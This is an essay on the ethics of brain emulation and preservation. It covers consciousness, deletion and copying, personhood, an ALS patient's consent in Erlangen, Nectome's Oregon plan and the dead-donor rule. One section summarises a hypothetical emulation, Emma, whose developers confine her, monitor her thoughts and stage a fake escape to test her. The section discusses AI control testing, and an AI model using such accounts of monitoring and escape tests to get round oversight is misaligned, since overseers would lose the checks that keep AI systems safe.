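### Whether the emulation would be conscious

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, including how its inner parts affect one another, and not on what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and conclude that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

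Chalmers reaches the same conclusion by returning to gradual replacement. The patient's behaviour never changes, because each device responds to every input just as the neuron it replaced did. At every stage the patient says that a sunset is vivid red. Suppose that by the end the patient has no experience at all. If the experience vanished suddenly, then replacing a single neuron out of 86 billion ended it. If it faded, then at some stage the patient saw a washed-out pink but sincerely reported vivid red, while reasoning perfectly well about everything else. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and infers that the experience would remain.

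Critics can deny that such a device is possible. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, lists features of the brain that a digital computer may only be able to approximate, such as continuous electromagnetic fields and neurotransmitters that drift freely. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, whose objections Chomanski (2022) summarises in *Sims and Vulnerability*, suggests that consciousness might arise from the brain's exchange of information between electrical and chemical forms. If these processes affect behaviour, an emulation that left them out would behave wrongly, and its builders could notice. If they don't, the critic again faces the case of Chalmers's patient, whose experience disappears while everything they say stays the same.

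The argument has a more serious gap. It ends with a skull full of devices, each of which acts physically on its neighbours as a neuron would, but most emulation projects plan to use ordinary computers, whose processors work through lists of neurons in memory. The argument would also have to show that consciousness survives the move from those devices to an ordinary computer, and integrated information theory implies that it does not.

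Some philosophers and scientists object that emulating a brain alone is not enough, because experience also depends on a body and its surroundings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers that functionalists can include the body and surroundings in what the builders have to reproduce. It is unsettled how good the body would have to be. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a worry that abilities the brain learned with one body would not carry over to another. They also describe a reply that the brain's own maps of the senses and muscles offer places to connect an adequate substitute, to which the emulation could adapt. There is no evidence from a human emulation for either view. A poor body could also cause suffering, since a mind that expects to breathe and gets no sign that it is breathing might well panic.

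Biological naturalists hold that consciousness belongs to living things. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a simulated fire burns nothing, and that we have no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything. He thought the brain had special causal powers. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a critic who complains that Searle loudly asserts these powers but never explains them.

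Seth notes that digestion and metabolism require particular materials, and suspects that consciousness is tied to life in a similar way. He does not think he has shown that conscious machines are impossible, and expects them to become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. It is unclear whether an emulation could be conscious on his view. Its software would be organised like a brain, but it would run on the kind of hardware he doubts can support consciousness, and any metabolism it had would be simulated.

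A familiar reply in the discussion around the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* is that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet but a simulated calculator does add. This shows that simulating some things is the same as doing them, but not that consciousness is one of those things, which is what the two sides disagree about. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner makes the more useful objection that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could share a property, that property gives no reason to rule out conscious machines.

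The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives the most specific reason to think that an emulation would feel nothing. It identifies consciousness with the causal power a system has over itself as a whole, beyond that of its separate parts, and measures this power with a quantity called Φ (phi). The theory assigns the brain a high Φ. The circuits in a conventional computer affect one another in much the same limited ways whatever program is running, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that the theory would probably treat the machine as many separate parts with no meaningful causal structure. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch conclude in *Consciousness* (2014) that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing.

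The same theory allows a silicon brain to be conscious if its circuits physically affect one another much as neurons do. A single scan could therefore produce a conscious being on one machine and an unconscious program on another, so the operators' choice of hardware would determine whether anyone could be wronged. Some people who work in preservation take this possibility seriously. McKenzie and colleagues note that some expect an emulation might need neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips built to work more like neurons.

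Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows consciousness to be arbitrarily high or low regardless of a system's psychological abilities. They think a good theory should help to explain why people talk about consciousness at all. An emulation would talk about its experiences through the same sequence of steps as the patient did. If those steps can produce such talk without any experience, it is hard to see how the patient's own words were ever evidence of experience. Supporters of the theory can answer that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does, so similar talk was never a reliable guide. This is consistent, but it gives up the most ordinary evidence people have about each other's minds.

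Anders Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that researchers might learn something philosophically relevant by asking a human emulation whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain. But Tononi and Chalmers would predict the same answers, since both expect a faithful emulation to talk like the original. A "yes" would therefore mostly confirm that the copy was accurate, while a puzzled "no" from an emulation that otherwise reasoned like the patient would be much more interesting.

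The gradual replacement argument, and the difficulty of explaining why an emulation would talk about consciousness if it had none, make it reasonable to give an accurate emulation a substantial chance of being conscious. No theory of consciousness is secure enough to justify ignoring that possibility or treating it as certain.

### Assuming the most

Sandberg began to worry about whether a brain emulation could be wronged after he switched off his office computer one evening and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was crushing as he walked across the floor, but that a more complex one might be worth caring about. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes the "principle of assuming the most". According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, this means researchers should assume that an emulation may feel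 and think whatever the original could, and treat it as they should treat the original. Under this principle, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

Researchers are likely to emulate animals on the way to emulating people, partly because the software might replace laboratory animals. Under Sandberg's principle, the replacement is an improvement only if researchers treat the software well. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain system out of the simulation. A programmer can set the output of a simulated pain-sensing neuron to zero and check that it stays there, whereas a drug given to a living animal might wear off. But fear and distress do not come only from those neurons, and an emulation without a pain system can't be used to test painkillers.

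Laboratories usually kill animals painlessly after an experiment. The equivalent for an emulation would be to halt the program, which can happen between two steps of the simulation, so the emulated animal would not go through dying. Whether it loses anything depends on whether it had a future worth having and whether anyone kept a copy.

The case for the principle is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Researchers who are needlessly gentle with an unconscious program waste some time, but researchers who are careless with a conscious one may cause agony, and could do so thousands of times before anyone noticed. Some researchers risk the worse mistake without much thought. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) mentions a team that simulated brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease and remarked in passing that virtual interventions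 face none of the limits on experiments with living people. That simulation was very probably too crude to suffer, but the remark would apply equally to a simulation that could.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes a more selective approach in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its capacity to feel a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He argues that precautions should be proportionate to those risks, as judged by panels of ordinary citizens informed by experts. Sandberg's principle is easier to apply, since anyone who knows how to treat the original animal knows how to treat its emulation. Birch's approach works better when precautions are expensive, or when an emulation clearly lacks most of what the original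 had.

### An emulated fly and a damaged person

The principle of assuming the most requires little when applied to a fly. It gives an emulated fly the same moral standing as a living one, and people swat living flies without hesitation. Someone who thinks swatting flies is fine has no reason to object to deleting the emulation.

Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, largely because of their behaviour and how their brains integrate information. That evidence does not automatically apply to Eon's simulated fly, whose model lacks learning and most internal states, so the simulation is a weak candidate and very probably not conscious. A future emulation that learned, and that gave up food to protect an injured leg, would be a much stronger candidate. Researchers could still take simple precautions now, by leaving out the neurons that detect injury unless an experiment needs them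 and by keeping such experiments short.

Scale matters more for emulations than for living flies, because a laboratory could run a million copies of one fly emulation overnight. The copies are the same, so either all of them can suffer or none can. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the program can suffer, there is the same chance that all million copies can, which is different from expecting a thousand of them to suffer while the rest do not. The laboratory would very probably do no harm, but there is a small chance it would do a great deal. A proportionate precaution might be to ask for better evidence on whether the program can suffer before the million runs than before the first.

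An emulation of a human brain could go wrong in ways that an emulation of a fly brain would not. Enough wrong guesses about which neurons excite others and which inhibit them could leave it confused, having something like a seizure, or in constant pain and unable to say so. Bradley and Saad describe an invented emulation called Emma, whose developers start from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers and adjust her by trial and error. Emma spends roughly a million years' worth of processing in states like dreaming or psychosis before she can think coherently. If the first real human emulations are generic, as Schons expects, their builders may well have to repair them while they are running.

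Under the principle of assuming the most, researchers would have to treat a damaged emulation as a patient. Sandberg draws the awkward conclusion that if it would be wrong to let a comparable biological patient die, it would be wrong to switch the emulation off. Researchers could end up with many emulations that consume resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. He also asks whether they may store a damaged emulation and try to make a better version.

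Pausing and storing the emulation seems the best option in most such cases. A paused emulation feels nothing and doesn't deteriorate, so its operators could wait for better tools. If it is in pain, pausing it ends the pain at once without ruling out recovery. But a temporary pause could become permanent, so someone would need a duty to return to the file and the money to do so.

Birch's approach leads to much the same treatment, because any system that copied a person's brain well enough to run would have a strong claim to be a sentience candidate. It also puts more weight on planning. The risks are foreseeable, so a team could agree before the first run on which patterns of activity would count as signs of distress and who has the authority to stop the run. They could begin with activity damped down, as in a sedated patient. Chomanski reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go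 further and ban research aimed at creating artificial consciousness, because its creators might be unable to recognise the suffering they caused. A ban on human emulation seems justified until someone builds a warning system for distress, but the same ban would be excessive for fly emulation.

### Deleting, pausing and changing speed

Unlike a dead person, a deleted emulation can be restored if its operator saved a copy. Aaronson proposes a rule for deletion that does not depend on whether the emulation is conscious. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, and thinks it is worse when they are more valuable or harder to replace. By this rule, deleting the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, while deleting one that has a backup seems at worst like property damage.

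Aaronson's rule explains why deleting the last copy would be so serious, and a court could apply it without settling the nature of consciousness. But it covers only loss, so it would not prohibit making an emulation suffer. Someone could torture an emulation for a year, then restore it from a copy made beforehand, and leave the world's store of knowledge as it was. Aaronson also allows a possible exception for destruction by the owner, but whether an emulation can have an owner other than itself is one of the main points in dispute.

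Deletion also comes closer to an ordinary death the longer an emulation has lived since its last backup. Sandberg calls being deleted and restored without one's recent memories a partial death. Losing a day this way is like forgetting a night of heavy drinking, but an emulation restored from a copy made 20 years earlier might not recognise its children. If copies have already become separate people, the existence of another copy is no comfort to the one facing deletion.

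Pausing is gentler, but it can still harm an emulation with friends outside the computer. If its operators pause it for 30 years, it wakes to find most of the people it knew are old or dead. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether emulations have a right to live in real time, so that they can take part in society.

Running an emulation faster raises the opposite problem. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time, the time that passes for the emulation, is what matters, and that it is proportional to the speed of the computation. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live through a year in under nine hours. A technician who left a distressed emulation running over a long weekend would put it through about eight years of distress. At the much slower speed of the Fudan simulation, an hour of pain would take five days to compute, but the emulation would still experience an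 hour of pain.

Nobody knows how to merge two copies of an emulation, which might seem to make deletion painless because the deleted copy's memories would be passed on. Memories are probably stored in the strengths of an enormous number of connections, so averaging two networks that have learned different things may damage both sets of memories. Emma, for example, is incoherent at first because she starts out as an average of many brains. Until a method exists, an operator who promises to merge a short-lived copy will in practice be deleting it.

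### Whether a repeated life counts again

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether running the same life many times is worth more than running it once. He imagines Alice, Bob and others, all equally admirable 21-year-olds dying of a disease that has spared their brains, with just enough time left to scan them. The operators can either give N of them one emulated life each or run Alice's emulated life N times. Every repetition of Alice's life is identical, including the outcome of each random event, and no copy learns of the others.

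If one good life is worth V, simple addition gives a total of NV for N runs of Alice or for N different lives. Running Alice repeatedly would be cheaper because it takes only one scan, so an operator who believed in simple addition should always choose her. Kent thinks most people will resist this conclusion. Some will hold what he calls replication inferiority, the view that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives. Others will hold replication futility, the view that the second run adds no value.

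Repeating a computation to create more experience is futile if identical computations produce only one set of experiences, however many machines carry them out. Kent notes that it is surprisingly hard to say how many runs a computer is performing, because someone could regard each wire as two thinner wires side by side and the machine as two machines. By contrast, Bostrom and Shulman say that two runs produce twice as much experience of exactly the same kind. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* also counts two physically distinct systems as two instances, just as two similar brains are not one person.

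Kent discusses only good lives. If futility also held for bad ones, a researcher who had put an emulation through one agonising hour could repeat that hour a thousand times without doing further harm. Few people would accept this. Much of futility's appeal seems to come from the thought that a universe of a billion identical Alices is less interesting than one of a billion different people. That is a reason to value variety, but it does not make any particular Alice's pain matter less to her.

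Exact repetition would be rare, because two emulations that receive different inputs soon drift apart. Kent argues that tiny differences, such as a slightly different shade in one spot of the visual field, can't make a large difference to value. Anyone who accepts futility therefore has to say how different two lives must be before both count fully. They need a distance d(L, L′) between lives L and L′, and a rule that lives less than a small ε apart differ in value by less than δ(ε), where δ(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. Kent recognizes the danger that such a measure might assign less value to the lives of people who live alike than to more varied lives.

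Cheap copying could also shorten emulations' lives. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator could delete an emulation and immediately replace it with a newer edition that earns more on the same hardware. If companies treated emulations as they treat software, enormous numbers of psychologically adult minds could live for days when they could have lived for centuries.

### Making an emulation safe

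Bradley and Saad mainly argue that making an AI safe could mistreat it, if it has moral status. They use Emma as their example because her mind resembles a human one, so readers can ask whether it would be acceptable to treat a human the same way. Her developers keep her in a secure facility and monitor her thoughts. They trick her into believing that she has escaped, to see what she would do, and when she chooses badly they erase her memory and adjust her. They cause her fear and anxiety until she stops having unwelcome thoughts, delete many earlier versions of her, and finally rent her out without paying her. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story, including deception, brainwashing, exploitation and confinement.

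The obvious defence of the deletions is that humanity has to protect itself. They reply that many of the deleted versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and that developers can hardly plead self-defence against a danger they knowingly created. The first reply is convincing, but the second is less convincing once Emma exists, because she would also endanger people who had no part in creating her, and they have a right to protection.

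Developers could easily avoid some of these wrongs. Safety doesn't require them to make Emma work for nothing or to train her with fear, and they could pause old versions instead of deleting them. Other wrongs are inherent in safety testing. To find out how Emma behaves when she thinks no one is watching, developers have to watch her without telling her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AI systems and compensating them once the danger has passed. This would make up for some harms, but compensation after deception is a poor substitute for consent. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have solved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. Their advice is easier to follow for human emulations than for other AI, because nobody is close to building an emulation.

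### Legal personhood

Chomanski thinks the most important fact about emulations is their vulnerability. On the definition he borrows, a person is extremely vulnerable if they need something in order to flourish, can get it from only one other party, and that party is free to withhold it. An emulation would depend in this way on whoever runs its computer. Chomanski compares creating one to accepting a genie's offer to bring a frozen embryo to life. The child would have an implant that lets its guardian alter its personality or kill it at will. He thinks accepting would be fine in a world where everyone reliably did the right thing, but monstrous among sadists. In the real world, whether it is acceptable depends on the institutions that restrain the guardian.

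He favours many competing institutions over a single authority. An emulation that could move to another host would be less at the mercy of its current one, but every additional host is another place from which someone could steal a copy. Bostrom and Shulman call for closer supervision, including inspections of privately owned computers and something like child protection services. They would require an AI's informed consent before anyone used it for work, if it can give consent. They say consent is not enough, because a builder could design a mind to agree to anything, or one unusually compliant emulation could copy itself into an enormous underclass.

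Treating emulations the same as human citizens would also cause problems. Sandberg asks whether each copy should get a vote, since a candidate could then create voters by making copies, and whether copies should divide the original's property. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the law might limit the political power of copies without denying that each has full moral status.

Legislatures could grant legal personhood without resolving the debate about consciousness. Companies already have it, and New Zealand gave it to the Whanganui River in 2017. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, mainly to settle who pays for the damage they do, but the Commission did not propose one. The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to artificial intelligence.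 A court might have to decide whether those laws cover a copy of a human brain.

No country appears to recognise a brain emulation as a legal person. The law would treat the scanned patient as dead and the emulation as software and data, so someone who tormented it might be liable for misusing another party's property, but not for assault. European Union and United Kingdom rules on animal experiments protect only living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so they exclude emulated mice as well as living flies. The first human emulation would therefore depend on whatever its operators had promised the patient, and could not itself sue them if they broke that promise.

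## Consent to brain preservation at the end of life

Doctors at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, have already had to decide what to tell a dying patient about reading memories from a stored brain. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties who had ALS. About two years after her first symptoms, the team gave her three options. She could donate nothing, give her brain to research that would use up the tissue, or have the hospital's brain bank store it whole.

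The team told her that new technology might one day map the brain's structure and that nobody could foresee the consequences. They also mentioned speculation that, in the distant future, someone might read out her memories or restore her brain's function. They did not recommend any of the options. She chose storage and gave written consent.

Six months later she could communicate only in writing and had begun to fall. She told her doctors that she wanted to end her life, a subject they had never raised. She showed them letters from an organisation that would help her do so for about €9,000 and asked whether they thought it trustworthy. The doctors discussed the alternatives with her, including a ventilator and palliative sedation, and referred her to a palliative care specialist. Four months after that, she told them she had arranged to die the following week and asked whether she could also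 donate her organs and have her brain preserved.

The hospital had no procedure for this. German rules make surgeons wait at least three hours after someone's heart stops before taking organs, and by then almost all of them are useless. The team could accept only her corneas, her spinal cord and her brain. She died at home. Germany treats assisted suicide as a non-natural death, so the police and a prosecutor had to release her body. Pathologists removed the brain the next morning, 20 hours after she died, and soaked it in formaldehyde for two weeks.

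A sample from the back of the brain, less than a millimetre across, still showed synapses and their sacs of neurotransmitter, but the dense mesh of fibres around the cells was full of holes. The hospital plans to store the brain at −150 °C. In two similar cases, a mortician and a prosecutor caused delays of more than 24 hours, and those brains had visibly begun to break down.

### What she agreed to

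A valid consent normally requires adequate information, the capacity to understand it, a free choice and the freedom to withdraw.

She was told honestly how speculative memory reading is, but the information she received left out the first day after death. By the week she died, the team knew that her body would have to wait for a prosecutor. German and colleagues report explaining why she could not donate her vital organs, but they mention no similar warning about her brain. For someone who hoped that her memories would survive, the likely damage from this delay mattered more than anything a doctor could say about future technology. The omission probably did her little harm, because she had already decided to die that week. The same omission would be a serious failing if a patient had brought forward their death in order to be preserved.

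Her capacity to decide seems to have been the least doubtful part of her consent. People with ALS commonly keep the ability to make decisions until late in the disease, and she had repeated her choices over many months. To understand brain preservation, a patient has to know that nobody can predict what technology will do, that the procedure will not treat their illness, and that they will be dead by every current legal and medical standard.

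She also appears to have chosen freely, since she raised both assisted dying and organ donation herself. But she agreed to brain storage six months before she first told the team that she wanted to die. German and colleagues recommend the reverse order for organ donors. They want independent doctors to approve the assisted death before anyone asks for consent to donation, so that the wish to help others does not become a reason to die. CAMAP, the association of Canadian clinicians who provide assisted dying, describes the same separation in Canada, where different teams handle the two decisions and patients donate to brain banks only at their own request. Nothing suggests that the offer of storage influenced the woman in Erlangen. Still, her case shows how hard it is to keep the decisions apart when a disease lasts for years and good care includes planning ahead.

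She could have withdrawn from any part of the plan until she died. According to BioEdge's (2026) summary, Canadian guidance lets patients withdraw from assisted dying or from donation at any time, and refusing donation does not affect their access to an assisted death. After death, a patient can no longer withdraw. Storing a brain whole leaves more options open than cutting it up for research, but other people will choose among them, guided at best by any instructions the patient left about later emulation.

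### Oregon's law and Nectome's plan

Nectome intends to avoid delays like the one in Erlangen by having its team in the building when the patient dies. Its service depends on Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, which voters approved in 1994 and which took effect in 1997. The act covers mentally capable adults whom doctors expect to die within six months. Two physicians must agree that the patient qualifies, and they must refer the patient for a psychological assessment if they doubt the patient's judgement. The patient must ask aloud twice, at least 15 days apart, and once in writing, at least 48 hours before receiving the prescription. Since 2020, doctors have been able to waive these waiting periods for patients who would probably die during them.

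According to Compassion & Choices' *An Introduction to Medical Aid in Dying* (2024), the doctor must also send the prescription straight to a pharmacy, nobody may inject the drugs, and the patient has to take them without help, usually by swallowing them or through a feeding tube. Lawsuits by Compassion & Choices, which campaigns for assisted dying, led Oregon and Vermont to drop their residency requirements in 2023, according to its guide *Medical Aid in Dying in Oregon and Vermont* (2023). Nectome could therefore accept clients from other states and countries.

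The rule against injections protects patients, because someone who is unsure can choose not to drink the mixture. But it is a problem for preservation, because swallowed drugs can take hours to kill, and a slow death damages the brain before the heart stops. In Canada or the Netherlands, where a doctor may inject the drugs, death usually comes within minutes.

In *Less Dead*, Song describes preservation as a planned event. The client and their family would spend a few days at a preservation centre in the Oregon foothills and say their goodbyes. The client would then take the drugs, and after they were declared dead, the surgeons would have to start within the twelve-minute window. Nectome would preserve the whole body, which would stay stable at room temperature for months. The family could therefore hold an open-casket funeral before the body was stored at −32 °C.

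The launch price was $250,000. In the spring of 2026 Nectome also sold preservations in advance for $100,000, and a $20,000 card whose discount grows each year. Someone who used the card after five years would still pay $112,500. Nectome says it will pass the preserved bodies to a separate non-profit, modelled on the fund that Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, uses to care for its patients. For each client it would set aside a hundred times the annual cost of storage and invest the money. The fund would last indefinitely if competent people managed it and its investments grew 1% a year faster than storage costs.

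When Song announced the plan, she told one commenter that there was no endowment "because we haven't preserved anyone yet" and another that the storage organisation had not been set up. Nectome was already selling to the public, and it still appears to have preserved no clients. A client who signs up early is therefore trusting an organisation that does not yet exist to look after them for a century.

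Nectome's clients would also have to donate their bodies to science. The company's Borys Wróbel says in *Huge leap for brain preservation* that it would then keep the brain and body essentially indefinitely, in the hope that someone could one day read out the information. Clients would thus pay for preservation while legally giving their bodies away. A consent form ought to explain what happens if the research conflicts with the client's hopes, and who could go to court on behalf of someone who is legally dead.

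Other organisations already offer preservation. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical fixation of the brain for $45,000 and of the whole body for $100,000, including an emergency response when a patient dies unexpectedly. The Oregon non-profit describes this as "a potential chance at revival", which is more modest than Nectome's claims. It also provides a form for relatives to sign up a loved one. If the person never said what they wanted, the relatives' signature gives legal permission but does not show whether that person would have agreed.

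### What a patient should hear about the odds

A patient considering brain preservation would probably ask doctors, among others, about its chance of success. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians, 150 of them in primary care. The median physician gave a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions would retain enough information in the brain for a future revival. About 28% found revival somewhat or very plausible, and 47% found it somewhat or very implausible.

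The survey collected opinions about something no physician has seen happen. The respondents were verified doctors, but few study how brains store memories. Those who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, which could mean that knowledge makes people more optimistic or that optimists read more about it. The same three authors ran the earlier survey of neuroscientists, so the same conflict of interest applies.

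Even if the 25.5% were right, it would not be the chance of waking up. Two more things have to happen, and the combined chance is a product:

P(patient survives) = P(brain keeps the information) × P(someone later runs an emulation, if it does) × P(the emulation is the patient, if someone runs one)

The table works this out for three imaginary advisers.

| | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist | Source of the figures |
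|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain keeps the information | 10% | 25.5% | 75% | survey opinion |
| Someone later runs an emulation | 5% | 20% | 50% | assumption |
| The emulation is the patient | 10% | 35% | 90% | assumption |
| All three | 0.05% | 1.8% | 34% | product |

The physicians supplied the middle figure in the first row. The 10% and 75% come from the earlier survey on memory, where neuroscientists' answers clustered around those two values. All the figures in the next two rows are invented for illustration. The 35% happens to match the share of philosophers who think a traveller would survive Parfit's machine, but the share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true.

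In the middle column, the chance falls from 25.5% to 5.1% once the adviser allows for the possibility that nobody ever builds the emulation, and then to 1.8%, or about 1 in 56, after allowing for doubts about identity. It would be lower in practice because the physicians' estimates assumed ideal conditions. If the surgery succeeded only half the time, 1.8% would become 0.9%. A brain preserved after a 20-hour delay, like the one in Erlangen, would have a much lower chance at the first step.

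Multiplying the chances of each step can also make the overall chance look too small. The estimate for each step must be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If people are running emulations from preserved brains, those brains evidently held the information, so someone who doubts the first step should not count that doubt again in the second. The steps can also share causes, since a society rich enough to store bodies for a century is more likely to be able to scan them.

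The most useful thing for a patient to know is that the optimist's estimate is nearly 700 times the sceptic's. No experiment can yet show which is closer to the truth. A doctor could fairly tell a patient that nobody has been revived after this procedure, that informed people's guesses range from almost no chance to about one in three, and that middling guesses are a few per cent or less. The patient should also hear that these figures leave out the ways an emulation could suffer.

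### Dying earlier for better tissue

The odds matter most when a patient is considering giving up some remaining life to be preserved well. Suppose a patient chooses to die two months early, and would otherwise have almost no chance of good preservation. With the middle figure of 1.8%, the gamble breaks even if the patient expects an emulated life of a little over nine years, as good month for month as the two months given up. The break-even length is about six months with the optimist's figure and more than 300 years with the sceptic's.

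This calculation will not persuade everyone, because a person might not trade a couple of months with their children for any number of later years. If an emulation could live for millennia, the calculation would also justify dying years early for even a tiny chance of becoming one. Anyone who finds that absurd should be wary of using the same reasoning to give up two months.

German and colleagues distinguish patients who want to die because of their illness, and also want preservation, from those who would choose to die mainly to be preserved well. For the first group, preservation adds little risk. The second group has a more troubling precedent in Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour who asked the California courts for permission to be frozen before the tumour destroyed his mind, and lost his appeal in 1992. He reasoned that waiting until the last moment would defeat the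 purpose, because a slow brain disease destroys what preservation is meant to save. Oregon's assisted-dying law would not help most people with dementia, because they can rarely still make the decision by the time they have six months left to live.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that people have a right to end their lives with help, whatever their reasons or state of health. German and colleagues think this right probably covers a death chosen for brain preservation. It would be strange to let people choose a death after which their brain decays but forbid one after which it is preserved. The argument is good, but the court also required that the decision be lasting, free of outside pressure and based in reality. A person who dies early because a salesman told them that revival was likely may not meet the last condition.

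German and colleagues cite Dutch figures that offer some reassurance. A quarter of deaths from ALS in the Netherlands between 2012 and 2020 involved assisted dying, and the patients who chose it did not live significantly shorter lives overall than those who did not, apparently because they waited until late in the disease. But preservation gives patients a reason to hurry that those patients did not have, so a clinic offering it should record how long its clients were expected to live and how long they waited.

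### Blood thinners and surgery before death

A blood thinner such as heparin helps keep the brain's vessels open, but it works best if the patient receives it while their heart is still beating. In organ donation, heparin is controversial because it protects the organs for somebody else, does nothing for the patient's symptoms and makes bleeding more likely. German and colleagues point out that part of this objection does not apply to preservation, because a patient who hopes to be revived takes the drug for their own sake. In the physician survey, 70.7% supported prescribing blood thinners to terminal patients to improve preservation and 11.7% opposed it.

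The physicians' support seems reasonable as long as the patient knows that the benefit is speculative. A single dose of heparin shortly before a death the patient has already chosen adds a small risk for a short time. The main danger is that the injection would feel like the start of the procedure and make it harder for the patient to back out. The Canadian guidance on *Deceased organ donation in conscious and competent patients* deals with a similar problem by having the team reaffirm the patient's consent to assisted dying before any step taken only to help donation. A preservation clinic could easily do the same before giving heparin, and tell the patient that they may still go home after the injection.

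Starting the surgery itself before the heart stops is a much bigger step. Nectome's staff write in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that the law could conceivably make an exception to allow it, but that no one has seriously considered this. Among the physicians, 44.3% supported starting before cardiac arrest in patients who combine preservation with assisted dying, 28.8% opposed it, and about 27% took neither side.

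The case for an exception is that the patient is going to die that day anyway, under deep sedation, and a few minutes without blood can ruin the brain they hope to preserve. The case against it is that the surgeon would become the person who kills the patient. A patient who wakes from a failed dose can still change their mind, which is impossible once fixative has replaced their blood. Nectome's own findings also weaken the case for an exception, since Song says that starting after death gives results comparable to her best laboratory work. If that holds in people, the law has little reason to let surgeons start earlier. If it fails in the first few clients, pressure for an exception will grow, and lawmakers should ask to see the images before agreeing to one.

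### The dead-donor rule

Under the dead-donor rule, surgeons may not remove vital organs until the donor is dead, and may not cause death by removing them. The rule can prevent willing patients from donating. Wayne Bender, an American with ALS, wanted to donate a kidney while alive and other organs after his death. Scientific American reports that his hospital's lawyers stopped the kidney donation because it might kill him, and that he later died too slowly for surgeons to use his other organs.

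In 2026 Robert Truog, a physician and bioethicist at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues proposed relaxing the rule for people who have already chosen euthanasia, the injection of lethal drugs by a doctor. Under what they call "death by organ donation", surgeons would end the patient's life by removing the working organs under anaesthetic. No country allows this. In Michigan Public's *A new proposal for organ donation sparks concern* (2026), Truog calls the practice ethical because the patients have chosen it. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, finds the idea creepy at first glance but less disturbing on reflection, provided there are strong safeguards. Lainie Friedman Ross of the University of Rochester considers it murder and thinks there are limits to what a person can consent to. Lori Andrews, a law professor, fears that it would make people distrust both assisted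 dying and organ donation.

German and colleagues propose a single hospital unit that would care for patients through an approved assisted death and then carry out any donation or preservation the patients had requested. They describe four variants that differ in how long the team waits.

| Variant | When the team starts | Likely effect on the brain | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long wait | hours after the heart stops, once loss of brain function is certain | too late for good preservation | the rule in Germany now |
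| Short wait | after a few minutes in which nobody touches the patient, to be sure the heart will not restart by itself | good if surgery is very fast | usual where surgeons may take organs after the heart stops |
| No wait | as soon as the heart stops | slightly better | would reinterpret the dead-donor rule |
| No separate death | under anaesthesia, so that the procedure itself ends life | probably best | breaks the dead-donor rule |

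They think the short wait would allow everything the unit needs to do. It probably would for organs, but the margin is thin for the brain. Many hospitals wait five minutes, and Nectome's surgeons took four and a half at their fastest in pigs. Matching that time would leave only two and a half of the twelve minutes for moving the patient and for mistakes. The proposed order of work also looks wrong for the brain, because the surgeons would remove the organs and take research samples before starting preservation. That could take far longer than twelve minutes, so the plan would work only if the cold solution that protects the organs also protected the brain.

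Supporters of the no-wait variant argue that a patient who has received lethal drugs can count as irreversibly dying. This is plausible for an injection but less so for drugs that the patient swallows, because some people vomit them up.

The dead-donor rule exists to stop doctors from killing one person to help another. Preservation has no recipient, so a defender of the fourth variant can say that the rule's main purpose does not apply. This answers the complaint that the patient becomes a mere means, but not Ross's objection, which is to the killing itself, whoever benefits. Andrews's worry about trust is also stronger when the surgeons work for a company that charges $250,000. Until someone shows that preservation works in people, the short wait is the most defensible of the four variants, because it requires the smallest change in the law while the evidence is weak.

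Patients would also have to choose between preservation and organ donation, because whole-body preservation, the only kind Nectome offers, is incompatible with donating vital organs. They should know that they might be giving up the chance to save several lives for a small chance of extending their own.

### Selling an unproven benefit

Nectome got into trouble over its claims before it had a service to sell. Korosec (2018) reported in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* that the company had collected more than $200,000 in deposits, including one from Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. At the time, Nectome planned to connect terminally ill clients to life support, anaesthetise them and pump in the preservative while they were still alive.

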